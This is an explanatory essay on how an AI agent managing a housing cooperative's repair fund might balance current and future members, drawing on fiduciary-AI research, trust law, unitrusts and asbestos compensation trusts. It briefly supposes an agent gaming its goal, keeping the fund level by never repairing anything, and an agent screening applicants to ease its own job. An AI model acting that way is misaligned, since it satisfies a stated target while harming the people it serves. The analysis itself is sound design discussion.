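# Balancing present and future beneficiaries when an AI serves a changing group of people

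## One agent acting for a group whose members come and go

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps with some independence, such as paying bills, hiring contractors, answering requests or moving money. It often acts for a group, and many groups outlast their members. Employees join a pension fund and later retire from it, households move into and out of a housing cooperative, and people sign up for an online service and drop it a month later. The agent may have to choose between giving more to today's members and saving more for those who join later. Trustees, fund managers and company directors faced this conflict long before computers, and lawyers, economists, voting theorists and computer scientists have each built tools for dealing with it.

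The beneficiary class is the group the agent acts to benefit. It is defined by a membership rule, such as "every household that holds a flat in the building", rather than a list of names, so it can include people who have not moved in yet or do not yet exist. A current beneficiary is a member who can receive benefits now. A cohort is a group of members who joined in the same period.

### Four kinds of changing class

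The oldest arrangement is a single fund with successive interests. For example, a man leaves his savings in trust, his widow draws the income for life, and the capital goes to the children when she dies. The widow is the current beneficiary, and the children are successor beneficiaries, whose turn comes when a current interest ends. The beneficiaries and their order are known, and only the date of the handover is uncertain. A pension fund or a cooperative instead serves an open class, in which new members keep joining, cohorts overlap, and newcomers bring contributions as well as claims.

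Sometimes a fixed sum of money has to cover an uncertain number of people who are entitled to it. A fund that compensates people for asbestos disease has to start paying long before it knows how many will fall ill, because the illness can take decades to appear. If it pays early claimants too much, it will run out of money before the last ones are paid. A service whose users come and go, such as a booking system or a chat assistant, may have no fund to divide. Its users share its capacity and whatever the system has learned from earlier users.

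A method that works for one kind of changing group can be useless for another. For example, a trust can resolve much of the conflict between a widow and her children by paying her the income and keeping the capital for them, but that method doesn't help a chatbot balance the interests of this month's users against those of next month's.

### The cooperative and its repair fund

Suppose a housing cooperative of 100 households puts an AI agent in charge of its repair fund of 1,000,000. The agent decides which repairs to order and when, whom to hire, and how to invest the balance. Each year some households leave and others replace them. Households don't take a share of the fund when they leave or buy one when they join. If five households leave each year, and each is equally likely to go, about 60 of today's households will still live there after ten years and about 21 after thirty.

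The households served by the building's fund are an open class, but the case also includes the other kinds of changing group. Each flat passes from one household to the next, nobody knows how many households the fund will serve over the building's life, and repair requests reach the agent one after another, as they would at any service.

Suppose the roof leaks. A patch costs 100,000 and lasts five years, while a new roof costs 600,000 and lasts forty. Ignoring interest and inflation, the new roof is cheaper per year, at 15,000 against 20,000. But a household that plans to move in five years does better with the patch, provided the agent spends the other 500,000 on insulation and kitchens that the household can enjoy before it leaves. An agent can just as easily make the opposite mistake and save against every conceivable failure, so that today's households live with a leaking roof while later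 ones inherit a large fund they paid nothing into.

Investment risk also divides present members from future ones. If the agent puts the whole fund into shares and the market falls by 30 per cent, the households living there at the time lose 3,000 each, through postponed repairs or higher charges. If the shares instead do well over thirty years, nearly four-fifths of the households that benefit will be ones that have not joined yet.

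Present members may also want to bind the agent. They could forbid it from ever letting the fund fall below 500,000, or have it sign a twenty-year maintenance contract. A minimum balance protects later members from a majority that overspends, but only if the next majority cannot repeal it. In that case, current residents are bound by the decisions of people who moved away long ago.

Other decisions change who belongs to the group. If the agent recommends building twenty more flats in the garden, the fund per household drops from 10,000 to about 8,300 when the new households arrive, although they will also pay charges for decades. An agent that screens applicants could make its job easier by favouring households that ask for little.

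Learning can also harm present members while helping future ones. To find out whether a cheap new sealant holds, the agent has to try it somewhere, say on a stairwell that ten households use. If it fails, those ten live with the damp, and every later household benefits from the knowledge. The loss to members in such a trial is called the exploration cost. A household that leaves before the results come in bears this loss but never uses the information.

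### Fiduciary duties for AI

The agent is in the position of what the law calls a fiduciary, a person who holds power over other people's affairs and has a legal duty to use it with loyalty and care towards them. Trustees, company directors, lawyers and doctors are the standard examples. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) set out a procedure for building such duties into software and give two reasons why the duties exist. People who entrust power to an expert are vulnerable to that expert, and no contract can spell out in advance everything the expert should do. Both reasons apply more strongly to a household that has not joined yet, because it has signed nothing and can neither watch the agent nor complain.

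Fiduciaries have a duty of loyalty, which bars them from putting their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they act. Benthall and Shekman include in loyalty a duty of impartiality for fiduciaries who serve several people with conflicting interests. These fiduciaries must not let self-interest or favouritism affect how they balance those interests, though they need not give everyone an equal share. Benthall and Shekman's procedure for designers has six steps: establishing the context, identifying the "principals" (the people the system serves), assessing their interests, combining those interests, checking that the system is loyal to the combined interests, and deciding how prudent it has to be.

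When a group's membership changes, even assessing its members' interests is difficult. Benthall and Shekman describe three kinds of data from which a system might learn what is good for its principals: their behaviour, their stated preferences, and measurements of their well-being. A household that won't move in for another eight years provides none of these. Benthall and Shekman also discuss a legal alternative, a standard based on the interests of a reasonable person in a given role, which can cover people who are absent. The agent can consider what any reasonable household would want from a roof without knowing which household will live under it.

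Their checklist also has the designer ask whether the system discounts future rewards, and by how much. The formula they use comes from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by reward:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β E V(s′) ]

The value V of a situation s is the reward r from the best available action a, plus β times the expected value of the next situation s′, where β is between 0 and 1. This fits one person waiting for their own reward, because β then measures only patience. In the cooperative, most of the rewards in year twenty go to other people, so β also sets how much their rewards count relative to those of current members.

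Suppose the agent estimates β from the choices of present households, one of the options Benthall and Shekman describe. A household that is perfectly patient, cares only about its own benefits and has a 95 per cent chance of staying each year will behave as if β were 0.95. An agent that copied this figure would count a benefit in year twenty at about 36 per cent of its worth, although the people living there then will get all of it. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary might usefully be more patient than its client, but they are thinking of a client who saves more now and is better off for it later. In the cooperative, the same patience moves money from one household to another.

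Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places fiduciary duties on the developer of an AI assistant, who still controls its behaviour, memory and updates as users come to rely on it. Loyalty then means setting those features in the user's interest rather than to keep the user engaged. Care means monitoring for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice. Good faith limits the purposes for which the developer may revise the system, and candour requires the developer to tell users about changes that matter to them. Lange analyses the individual relationship between user and developer, and explicitly leaves conflicts between users "whose interests cannot be served at once" for later work.

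Lange's account does not obviously extend to people who have not yet joined. For Lange, the duties arise because the developer undertakes, through the product's design, to act for the user, and the user relies on it. Someone who has not signed up does not yet rely on it. Lange also proposes an internal review of each important revision against the relationship in which users have already invested, which gives long-standing users a safeguard that newcomers lack. From fiduciary law, Lange takes a sequence of remedies for a conflict of interest: eliminate it, neutralise it if that fails, and otherwise stop the activity. These remedies suit a developer who profits from engagement, but no one can eliminate the conflict between this year's households and those of twenty years from now, and stopping the agent would leave a leaking roof unrepaired.

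The loyalty argument does apply to the company that supplies the agent. The building's current households decide whether to renew the company's contract, so a supplier that tunes the agent to their satisfaction scores has a commercial reason to favour them over later members. This is the kind of conflict of interest Lange has in mind.

### Whether an AI can be a trustee

Brown, in *AI and trusteeship* (2025), draws on English trust law to reject the idea of an AI trustee. The Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees delegate certain functions to agents, nominees and custodians, but the law assumes that each of these is a legal person who can bear responsibility, and an AI is not one. Brown also argues that trusteeship depends on human conscience and discretion. A trustee may have to decide whether to sue a debtor or write off the claim, or whether to turn down the highest bid for a property because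 the bidder is in financial difficulty. In Brown's view, an AI might maximise returns, but it cannot appreciate what fairness between classes of beneficiary requires.

One of Brown's examples is *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987). A trust held 999 of the 1,000 shares in a company that owned a hotel in Torquay, and a man who had inherited a claim to 46/80 of the trust's shares asked for them. Because buyers pay extra for a majority holding, which brings control of the company, his portion would have been worth more than 46/80 of the total value. The court instead had the trustees sell the shares on the open market. Brown thinks current AI cannot make such a judgement.

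That is the weaker part of the objection. Brown reports no test of an AI system on such a case, but a program can apply the principle that decided *Duker*, that a controlling stake is worth more than its fraction of the shares. The point about legal personality is harder to answer. A court can order a careless or dishonest trustee to make good the loss, but it cannot order anything comparable from software. Much of the appeal to conscience may rest on this difference.

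Brown also summarises the other side. Anselmo Reyes thinks an AI could become an acceptable trustee for express trusts (those created deliberately), with human "protectors" assisting it and contractual remedies for programming errors. Aleksei Gudkov likens an AI to a "quasi-person" to whom people could assign fiduciary responsibility. Zhaoyi Li, writing about company boards, thinks AI may one day take on fiduciary obligations but insists on keeping a human in the loop.

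Brown adopts Li's condition, which leads to a workable reply. An AI can keep the records, monitor the investments and calculate what each member of a large class should receive, while a human trustee makes the decision and is accountable for it. In the cooperative, the agent would prepare the repair plan, an elected board would sign it, and the agent would carry it out.

This settles who is liable but not how to balance present and future households, because present households elect the board from among themselves. Brown also warns of a "super-trustee" effect, in which heavy reliance on the system distorts the human's own decision. A board that approves every repair from the agent's ranked list has in practice adopted the agent's balance between present and future households.

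### Who belongs to the group

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) model an AI system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, which takes an input X and the stated preferences P of n stakeholders and returns an outcome Y. This lets them ask standard questions from voting theory about the system, such as whether a stakeholder ever gets a worse outcome by taking part. They use "stakeholders" to mean everyone the system affects, but add in their conclusion that they "have not specified who exactly the stakeholders are".

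Bachmann and colleagues also extend the model to a series of decisions, to check whether some group loses repeatedly. The inputs, preferences and outcomes vary over time, but the n stakeholders stay the same. The preferences of a household that joins the cooperative in year eight are therefore not counted in years one to seven, even though the decisions made in those years determine the state of its roof. The researchers would let a democratic procedure, perhaps a deliberative council with expert advisers, decide how much weight each group gets. In the cooperative, the council would consist of current residents unless someone designed it otherwise.

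*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes Claude's principals from other people. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Claude acts on their behalf and gives weight to their instructions. It should also weigh the interests of other people, such as third parties in a conversation, but it does not act for them. A household that has not joined the cooperative can give no instructions, so under this distinction it would at most count as a third party.

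Askell and colleagues also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". This comes close to reasoning about a class, but the exercise is meant for messages that most people send innocently and a few send with bad intent. It does not involve weighing the interests of earlier users against those of later ones. The document's longer-term passages concern a user's own long-term flourishing, catastrophes that would damage the world's "long-term prospects", and the danger that AI will serve a narrow class of people rather than "humanity as a whole". They deal with either one person over time or everybody, while the future members of a particular fund or service fall somewhere in between.

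OpenAI similarly pairs two aims when it presents its Model Spec, the company's framework for model behaviour. It wants models to meet the needs of users and developers, and it wants artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that neither the benefits nor the control of AI should end up with a few people. The company's 2018 charter explicitly used the language of trusteeship, stating "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. That article finds the commitments in the company's 2026 principles vaguer. Humanity is also a group of beneficiaries whose members come and go, and the charter's sentence doesn't specify whether it includes people who are not yet born.

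## How trust law divides a fund between current and successor beneficiaries

English courts have divided funds between present and future beneficiaries for more than two centuries. A will that provides for a widow and then her children may leave investments on trust "for A for life, with remainder to B". A, the life tenant, receives the income, and B, the remainderman, receives the capital after A dies. The Ministry of Justice's *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* (2013), the official notes to a statute that reformed this area, compares capital to a tree and income to its fruit. For example, an office block is capital and its rent is income.

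The rule spares trustees from deciding what A or B deserves, but their choice of investments still largely determines who gains. If they put 1,000,000 into bonds that pay 5 per cent interest and never grow in value, A receives 50,000 a year. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the 1,000,000 that B receives after twenty years will buy only what 554,000 buys today. If the trustees instead buy shares that return 7 per cent a year, 2 per cent as dividends and 5 per cent as growth, A's first payment falls to 20,000, while B receives a fund worth about 1.47 million in today's money. The shares earn more in total, but A gets more from the bonds in each of the first nineteen years.

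Trustees who must be fair to both current and successor beneficiaries therefore have to choose investments partly by whether the returns will come as income or capital. The Law Commission, which proposes law reform for England and Wales, said in *Capital and Income in Trusts* (2009) that this can leave a trust with much lower returns than it could otherwise have earned. Barristers it consulted doubted this. They said many family trusts had earned their best returns from property, although the courts had not recognised it as a balanced investment, so the need for balance had not stopped trustees from buying it.

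### Howe, Allhusen and the 2013 Act

Over time the courts added corrections for cases where the basic rule gave lopsided results. The rule in *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* (1802) applied to assets that pay well now but lose their value, such as a copyright that will soon expire. If a will left the rest of an estate to A and then to B, and the trustees had no authority to invest in such an asset, they had to sell it and reinvest the money. Until they sold it, A received a fixed rate on its estimated value, traditionally 4 per cent, instead of the actual income. If a copyright worth 100,000 earned 15,000 in a year, A received 4,000 and the trustees added the other 11,000 to capital.

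*Re Earl of Chesterfield's Trusts* (1883) helped A in the opposite situation, where the trust holds something that pays nothing for years. Suppose 100,000 arrives after ten years. The trustees work out what sum would have grown to 100,000 over that time at 4 per cent compound interest, which is about 67,600 ignoring tax. They treat that sum as capital and pay A the other 32,400 as overdue income.

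The rule in *Allhusen v Whittell* (1867) divides the payment of a dead person's debts between capital and income. Executors can take a year or more to pay those debts, and in the meantime the money they will use earns income. If A kept all that income, A would profit from money owed to the creditors. The rule puts A and B in roughly the position they would have been in if the executors had paid on the day of death. If the estate earns 5 per cent and the executors pay a debt of 100,000 after one year, about 95,200 comes from capital and 4,800 from income.

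When one beneficiary took over from another, the Apportionment Act 1870 required trustees to treat income as building up evenly from day to day. In the Ministry of Justice's example, shares pay dividends on 1 December and 1 February, and A dies on 1 January and B takes over. Half of the February dividend goes to A's estate and half to B.

Under the Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013, the four rules do not apply to trusts created on or after 1 October 2013 unless the terms of the trust bring them back. The Ministry of Justice explains that professional drafters had usually excluded the rules, and that other trustees had either ignored them or made complex calculations over very small sums. In a new trust, A keeps whatever a wasting asset earns, and the executors take debts from capital alone. Both changes benefit A. Property that pays nothing until later counts entirely as capital, which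 benefits B. A dividend goes to whoever is entitled to income on the day it arises.

Parliament thus gave up some accuracy to save trustees work. An AI agent would have less reason to make that trade-off, because it could do the *Allhusen* calculation for every bill with almost no effort. But faster arithmetic would not fix the old rules' other faults. The rules in *Howe* and *Chesterfield* used a fixed 4 per cent whatever the market paid, and *Howe* dates from a time when trustees saw shares as a danger to capital rather than a protection against inflation. The courts' rules also covered only a few situations.

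The Act also dealt with a larger distortion in how trusts treat payments from companies. Since *Bouch v Sproule* (1887), trusts have followed company law in classifying these payments as income or capital, so a company's directors could decide whether A or B received them. The oddest results came when a company split in two and gave its shareholders shares in the new company. Depending on how the lawyers arranged the split, those shares could count as income, and A could receive much of what had been B's capital. The 2013 Act treats them as capital, even in older trusts. It also lets trustees compensate A from capital if the company would probably have paid a dividend had it not split.

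The Law Commission had wanted to go further and let trustees of private trusts move receipts between income and capital whenever fairness required it. Trustees could then have invested for the highest total return, meaning income and growth together, and divided the proceeds afterwards. The Commission dropped the plan because of its tax consequences. However, the 2013 Act lets charities with a protected endowment adopt total return investment by passing a resolution.

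### The duty of impartiality

All these rules were attempts to apply the duty of impartiality, which requires trustees to give due regard to every beneficiary's interests but does not require equal shares. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1985), a pension fund case, the judge described trustees as "holding the scales impartially between different classes of beneficiaries". In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1988), another judge preferred to say simply that trustees must act fairly.

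The Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, spells out what due regard means for a trust with a life tenant. The trustee must produce a reasonable income for the life tenant and preserve the property for whoever comes next. The trustee need not endanger the capital to get a larger income, but must not sacrifice income just to make the capital grow.

CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a chapter of a free law textbook, reprints a 1945 New Jersey case in which the trustee asked the court how to apply this duty. Frederick Hemsley had left a trust of about 3 million dollars. His widow, aged 87, received two-thirds of the income, and his daughter, aged 60, received the rest. The capital would go to the daughter's three adult children. If one of them died before the daughter, that grandchild's share would go to his or her children. A court-appointed guardian represented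 the five great-grandchildren, who were all minors.

More than half of the original fund was in tax-free bonds that had risen in price. Selling them would have added about 231,000 dollars to the capital. But the trustee planned to reinvest in taxable government bonds that paid 2 per cent, and the family was in a high tax bracket. According to the family's figures, the widow would have lost 58 per cent of her after-tax income from the trust and the daughter 46 per cent. Over ten years, together they would have lost at least 366,000 dollars of tax-free income.

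The experts disagreed about whether to sell. One, called on behalf of the great-grandchildren, said he would sell if he considered only the future beneficiaries but would keep the bonds if he considered everyone. The judge held that the family's taxes were relevant. He also held that the trustee could not rely on the women still having enough to live on, because a trustee owes life tenants the highest income consistent with the safety of the capital. In his view, the sale would help only great-grandchildren who might never inherit, at the expense of everyone else.

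The case shows that impartiality does not mean making the fund as large as possible. Applying it also depends heavily on the facts. The judge could compare a gain of 231,000 with an income loss of 366,000 because he knew the people, their ages and their tax rates. If the income loss had been 100,000, the Restatement's formula would not have given him a way to weigh it against the gain.

### The Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act

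American law has moved from detailed corrections towards a general power to put things right. In July 2018, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for US states to adopt, approved the Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act to replace a 1997 model act. ("Principal" is the American word for capital.) Florida is among the states that have adopted a version, and its law took effect on 1 January 2025 (Gaymon, 2025, *Florida Adopts More Flexible Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act for Trusts*).

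Section 201 requires trustees to act in good faith, do what is fair and reasonable to all beneficiaries, and be impartial except where the terms of the trust show an intention to favour someone. Trustees may move money between income and capital, or switch to paying out a fixed percentage of the fund, if they think doing so would help them be impartial.

Before doing either, they have to consider eleven factors:

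- the terms of the trust
- its nature, its standards for making payments and how long it should last
- how the Act's ordinary rules would divide receipts and expenses between income and capital
- the desirability of liquid assets and a regular income
- the desirability of preserving the capital and making it grow
- whether a beneficiary uses an asset or might use it, for example by living in a house the trust owns
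- how far the capital has risen or fallen in value
- whether the terms allow or forbid the trustee to save up income or spend capital
- how far the trustee has already done so in earlier periods
- present and expected economic conditions
- the likely tax consequences

The Act assigns no weights to these factors. Regular income and capital growth are both on the list, and the trustee must decide how much of one to give up for the other. The list helps the trustee avoid overlooking something, such as the extra capital that a life tenant received in earlier years.

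Florida added a twelfth factor, "the identities and circumstances of the beneficiaries" (Public.Law, *Fla. Stat. 738.201*). In England, the judges in *Nestle* thought trustees could consider personal circumstances when choosing investments. But when the Law Commission first proposed its power to move money between income and capital, it wanted trustees to ignore those circumstances. It feared that trustees would use a power meant to keep the trust in balance to hand out money to whoever seemed to need it.

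Section 203 contains the power to adjust, which lets the trustee move money between income and capital. The choice of investments therefore no longer determines how the beneficiaries share the return. With the share portfolio that returned 7 per cent but paid only 20,000 in dividends, the trustee could keep the shares, move another 20,000 from capital to income, and pay A 40,000. If the trust instead held high-yielding assets that were losing value, the trustee could move some of the income to capital.

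The 1997 Act already gave trustees a power of this kind, but only under three conditions: the trustee was investing as a prudent investor, the trust's terms defined payments by reference to income, and the ordinary rules had failed to produce a fair result. The 2018 Act requires only that an adjustment would help the trustee to be impartial. In the ACTEC Foundation's *The New Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act*, the lawyer who served as the drafting committee's reporter calls the wider power one of the most significant changes.

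However, trustees have no duty to use the power or even to consider using it, so a passive trustee can leave A living on 2 per cent dividends for years without breaking any rule about adjustments. The Law Commission's proposal would have required trustees to consider using the power.

The 2018 Act also replaced the 1997 act's term "remainder beneficiary" with "successor beneficiary". The older term suits B, who takes what remains and brings the trust to an end, but many modern trusts do not end that way. In one of CALI's examples, a daughter receives the income for life, and the assets then pass into a second trust for her father's grandchildren, so no grandchild receives the capital outright. Some trusts now run for many generations, with one income beneficiary following another. The 2018 Act therefore uses a term that fits whether the next person receives capital, income or the use of a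 property. The term also suits a housing cooperative, where one household follows another and none takes the fund.

### Paying out a fixed percentage

Adjusting every year takes judgement and can lead to disputes. A unitrust avoids much of this by paying current beneficiaries a set percentage of the fund's value each year, whatever income the fund earns. Article 3 of the 2018 Act lets a trustee convert an ordinary trust into a unitrust without going to court if the trustee notifies the beneficiaries and none of them objects. The percentage can be fixed or follow a published index.

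The table below shows how A and B would fare with the same shares at different payout rates. The fund starts at 1,000,000 and returns 7 per cent a year, including 2 per cent in dividends, while inflation is 3 per cent. The trustees make each payment at the end of the year, based on the fund's value at the start of that year. The last two columns are adjusted for inflation.

| Rule | First payment | Total paid over 20 years | Fund after 20 years |
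|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends only | 20,000 | 483,000 | 1.47 million |
| 3% unitrust | 30,000 | 659,000 | 1.21 million |
| 4% unitrust | 40,000 | 800,000 | 1.00 million |
| 5% unitrust | 50,000 | 913,000 | 0.82 million |

At a 4 per cent payout, the fund grows to 1,070,000 in the first year, pays out 40,000 and keeps 1,030,000, just enough to match inflation. That payout roughly fits the economist John Hicks's definition of income, quoted by the Law Commission, as the most a person can consume in a period and still expect to be as well off at the end of it. By that definition, the traditional rule pays A only half of the fund's income.

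A unitrust also changes what A wants the trustees to buy. Under the traditional rule, A preferred bonds that paid 5 per cent to shares that returned 7. Under a 4 per cent unitrust, either investment would pay A 40,000 in the first year, but the fund and A's payments would grow faster with shares. A and B therefore both gain from a higher total return. They may still disagree about risk, since an 87-year-old has less time than her grandchildren to wait for a market to recover.

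A and B still disagree about the payout rate. Over twenty years A receives 254,000 more at 5 per cent than at 3, and B's fund ends up about 390,000 smaller. A 5 per cent trust pays more than a 4 per cent trust for the first twenty-three years and less in every year after that, so a current beneficiary who expects to be one for only twenty years has no selfish reason to choose 4 per cent.

US tax regulations narrow the choice of rate. The IRS's *Definition of Income for Trust Purposes* (2004) accepts a unitrust rate of 3 to 5 per cent under state law as a reasonable way to divide a trust's total return. The 2018 Act keeps unitrusts within the same range if they rely on certain tax benefits. Two people who commented on the draft regulations asked the IRS to accept any percentage that a state allowed, but it declined. Some tax rules apply only if the current beneficiary receives what has traditionally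 counted as income, so the IRS was looking for rates that would produce about the same amount over a long period, not for the fairest division between generations. It accepts both 3 and 5 per cent, though the fund in the table grows at 3 per cent and shrinks at 5.

State legislatures have chosen differently within that range and sometimes outside it. When the Law Commission surveyed them in 2009, Pennsylvania set the rate at 4 per cent, Delaware let trustees choose a rate between 3 and 5 per cent, and Missouri set a minimum of 3 per cent but no maximum.

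No rate is safe in all conditions. If the shares in the example returned 6 per cent instead of 7, a 4 per cent unitrust would leave 0.82 million after twenty years, the same as the 5 per cent unitrust in the table. The trustees have to set the rate before they know the return, so their choice relies partly on a forecast.

Many unitrusts apply the percentage to an average of past values so that payments vary less with the market. Pennsylvania's rule averages over three years, or twelve values for a fund valued every quarter. Suppose a fund has stood at 1,000,000 for three years, then drops to 700,000 and stays there. In the first quarter after the fall, the average is still 975,000, so a 4 per cent unitrust pays at a rate of 39,000 a year, about 5.6 per cent of the fund's current value. The rate takes twelve quarters to fall to 28,000. Over that time, current beneficiaries receive about 16,500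 more than they would have without averaging, which leaves less in the fund for successors. After a sudden rise, averaging instead reduces payments to current beneficiaries and leaves more for successors.

### What an AI agent can take from trust law

With a fixed payout, an AI agent could seek the best total return at an acceptable level of risk, while people who answer for the decision set the payout rate openly. This would be much easier to supervise than an agent that shifted value between present and future members through hundreds of separate investment choices. In a trust, the founder, the legislature or a trustee who owes duties to both current and successor beneficiaries may choose the rate. But in the housing cooperative, it would probably be a board elected by current households, most of which will have moved out within twenty years.

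A percentage also works poorly when spending comes in large lumps. With a 4 per cent payout, the cooperative's fund of 1,000,000 would provide 40,000 a year, and a new roof at 600,000 would use up fifteen years of payments. The Law Commission warns that percentage trusts do not suit a trust with a single asset, such as a farm, or one whose assets are hard to value. Most of the cooperative's wealth is in one building that it cannot sell piece by piece. If the board told the agent only to keep the repair fund level after inflation, the agent could succeed by never repairing anything, and later households would inherit a building in disrepair. A sound rule would have to count the condition of the building as part of the capital.

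Section 201's list of factors is easier to transfer. An agent could review a similar list before each major decision and consider how long the group is likely to last, what current members have already received and how the assets have changed in value. Florida's twelfth factor is riskier. An agent may know a great deal about the 100 households now in the building, including who is ill and who has lost a job, but it knows nothing comparable about households that will arrive in ten years. If it gives weight to every hardship it can see, it will tend to favor current households, even if later ones turn out to be poorer.

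The largest gap concerns the founder. Under trust law, impartiality is only the default, and trustees must follow the terms of the trust if these favour someone. Courts look for the founder's wishes first. One New Jersey judge doubted that a man who leaves his family an income could mean to "starve the life tenant for the benefit of remaindermen" he had often never met. In Hemsley's case, the will was written in 1905 and changed in 1911 and 1914, and the judge would not guess what Hemsley would have wanted under the tax rates of the 1940s. He applied the general duty of impartiality because Hemsley's words did not settle the question.

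A cooperative, or the users of an online service, may never have had a founder who gave such instructions. Current members can write some, but without a founder's authority. A man who tells his trustees to favour his widow is giving away his own money, whereas households that tell the agent to favour current residents are directing money that earlier households partly paid in and that later ones will need. If the agent treats their instructions like the terms of a trust, they can override the duty of impartiality whenever it works against them. If it refuses, it has only the general standard of what is fair and reasonable to everyone, and it could use that standard to defend a payout of 3 per cent about as well as one of 5.

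## Sharing a limited fund when nobody knows how many will claim

Trustees can divide a fund into shares only if they know how many people will take one. Suppose a man's will leaves 120,000 to "such of my grandchildren as reach 21", and his children are still having babies when the eldest grandchild turns 21 and asks for her money. The trustees cannot tell whether she is due a quarter of the fund or a ninth.

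English courts settle this by closing the class. Under the rule from *Andrews v Partington* (1791), once the first member becomes entitled to a share, nobody born later can join. If there are four grandchildren on the eldest's twenty-first birthday, she gets 30,000 that day, and a fifth born a week later gets nothing. The three younger ones stay in the class and take their shares if they reach 21. If one of them dies at 15, the other three divide that share, so the eldest may later receive another 10,000 but will never have to pay anything back.

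Lawyers call this a rule of convenience. Without it, the eldest might have to wait until no more grandchildren could be born. It is only a presumption about what the will means, and clear words in the will can exclude it.

Closing a fund to people not yet born puts the whole loss on them. That may be tolerable when they lose a gift they never counted on, but it would be much harsher in a fund that compensates people for asbestos disease. The people who will claim from such a fund in thirty years have already worked among the dust, so it would have to shut out workers who are not ill yet. RAND, a research organisation that surveyed the largest American asbestos trusts, points out that these workers would have nowhere else to claim, because the court order behind such a trust also bars them from suing the company. US bankruptcy law therefore keeps the class open and requires these trusts to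 treat present and future claims in much the same way, so everyone gets a fraction of their claim when there is too little money.

### The payment percentage

An asbestos trust first values each valid claim, either from a published schedule of diseases or by reviewing the individual case. It then pays a fraction of that value, called the payment percentage, so that it can pay later claimants the same fraction. If a claim is worth $110,000 and the payment percentage is 20 percent, the claimant receives $22,000.

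The percentage is the fund's assets divided by the expected present value of all present and future claims:

p = A / [ C₀ + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … ]

A is the value of the assets after setting aside the cost of running the fund. C₀ is the full value of the claims already waiting, C₁ the full value of those expected in a year's time, and so on. The yearly return the fund expects on its investments is r. If the assets exceed the claims, the fund pays in full.

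Later claims are divided by powers of 1 + r because money set aside now will grow, not because a later claimant's illness counts for less. At a return of 5 per cent, 754 today is enough to pay 20 per cent of a 10,000 claim in twenty years. If the fund earns only 3 per cent, 754 will pay less than 14 per cent of that claim. An optimistic investment forecast therefore favours early claimants, just as a low forecast of claims does.

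The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Fifth Amended and Restated* (2021) rules require trustees to estimate the number, types and values of present and future claims. Trustees must compare these estimates with the trust's assets, how easily those assets can be sold, and expected expenses. The aim is to pay everyone "a comparable percentage of full value".

Suppose the administrator of a fund of 100 million expects 10,000 claims of 10,000 each, and so starts paying claims in full. But 50,000 claims arrive, worth 500 million. If the administrator notices after paying the first 5,000 claimants, 50 million is left for the other 45,000, whose claims total 450 million, and they each get about 11 per cent of what they claimed. With a correct forecast, the administrator could have paid everyone 20 per cent.

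Raising the forecast by too little leaves less for the last people to claim. Suppose that after those first 5,000 payments the fund raises its forecast only to 20,000 claims. It then pays the next 5,000 people a third of their claims. When it later corrects the forecast to 50,000, it can pay the remaining 40,000 people only about 8 per cent of theirs.

### The Manville trust

The best-documented case is the trust for people harmed by the products of Johns-Manville, which had roughly 30 per cent of the American asbestos market. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust took over its liability for asbestos injuries in 1988. Lederer (2005), the trust's chief financial officer, described the trust's record to a Senate committee in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*.

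The trust started with about 2.2 billion dollars. The bankruptcy plan's 1986 disclosure statement included an estimate of 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's life, and according to RAND, the trust at one point expected claims to average about 25,000 dollars. The total would be about 2.1 to 2.5 billion dollars, so paying everyone in full looked feasible. The trust paid claimants in the order they filed.

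More than 100,000 claims arrived within twelve months. Some had built up during the six years of bankruptcy, and others came from mass screenings that law firms had organised. The trust paid claims in order of filing, so once people could see that the claims were outgrowing the money, they had a strong reason to file quickly. According to *In Re Joint Eastern & Southern Dist. Asbestos Lit* (S.D.N.Y. 1991), a judgment of the New York federal courts, by May 1990 the trust had committed its current assets to a small portion of the claims and had nothing to pay the vast majority of injured people. The courts stopped payments until 1995, except to people in urgent medical or financial need.

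A new distribution process then took effect, with new forecasts and payments of 10 per cent of each claim's value. Claims again exceeded the forecasts, and in June 2001 the trust cut payments to 5 per cent for claims filed since about October 2000. Austern (2002) told the Senate, in *Testimony of Mr. David T. Austern*, that the trust had paid 2.9 billion dollars to about 500,000 claimants by August 2002. That was more than its entire original funding, which had grown through investment. By September 2005 the trust had received over 690,000 claims, paid 3.4 billion dollars and still held about 1.7 billion.

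The trust also changed its schedule of values in 2002, deciding that the second cut in the percentage should reduce some later claimants' payments much more than others'. It raised the value of a claim for mesothelioma, a cancer strongly linked to asbestos, from 200,000 to 350,000 dollars. A mesothelioma patient's payment therefore fell by only an eighth, from 20,000 at the old percentage to 17,500 at the new one. For lung cancer without other signs of asbestos disease, the value fell from 60,000 to an average of 40,000, and the payment fell from 6,000 to about 2,000.

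### Why the forecasts failed

The first forecast came from Alexander Walker, who predicted in 1983 that 45,000 people would claim between 1982 and 2009. In 1993 the trust's consultants expected about 302,000 future claims, and a panel appointed by the courts expected 317,000. The consultants raised their figure to 511,000 in 1995 and 550,000 in 1997. In 2001 they gave an average of 1,422,000, but in 2005 a different firm brought the figure down to about 900,000. Lederer compared three of these forecasts with the claims that had arrived by 2005:

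| Year of forecast | Future claims expected | Actual cancer claims | Actual non-cancer claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 302,000 | 77% above forecast | 163% above forecast |
| 1997 | 550,000 | 40% above forecast | 12% above forecast |
| 2001 | 1,422,000 | 8% below forecast | 22% below forecast |

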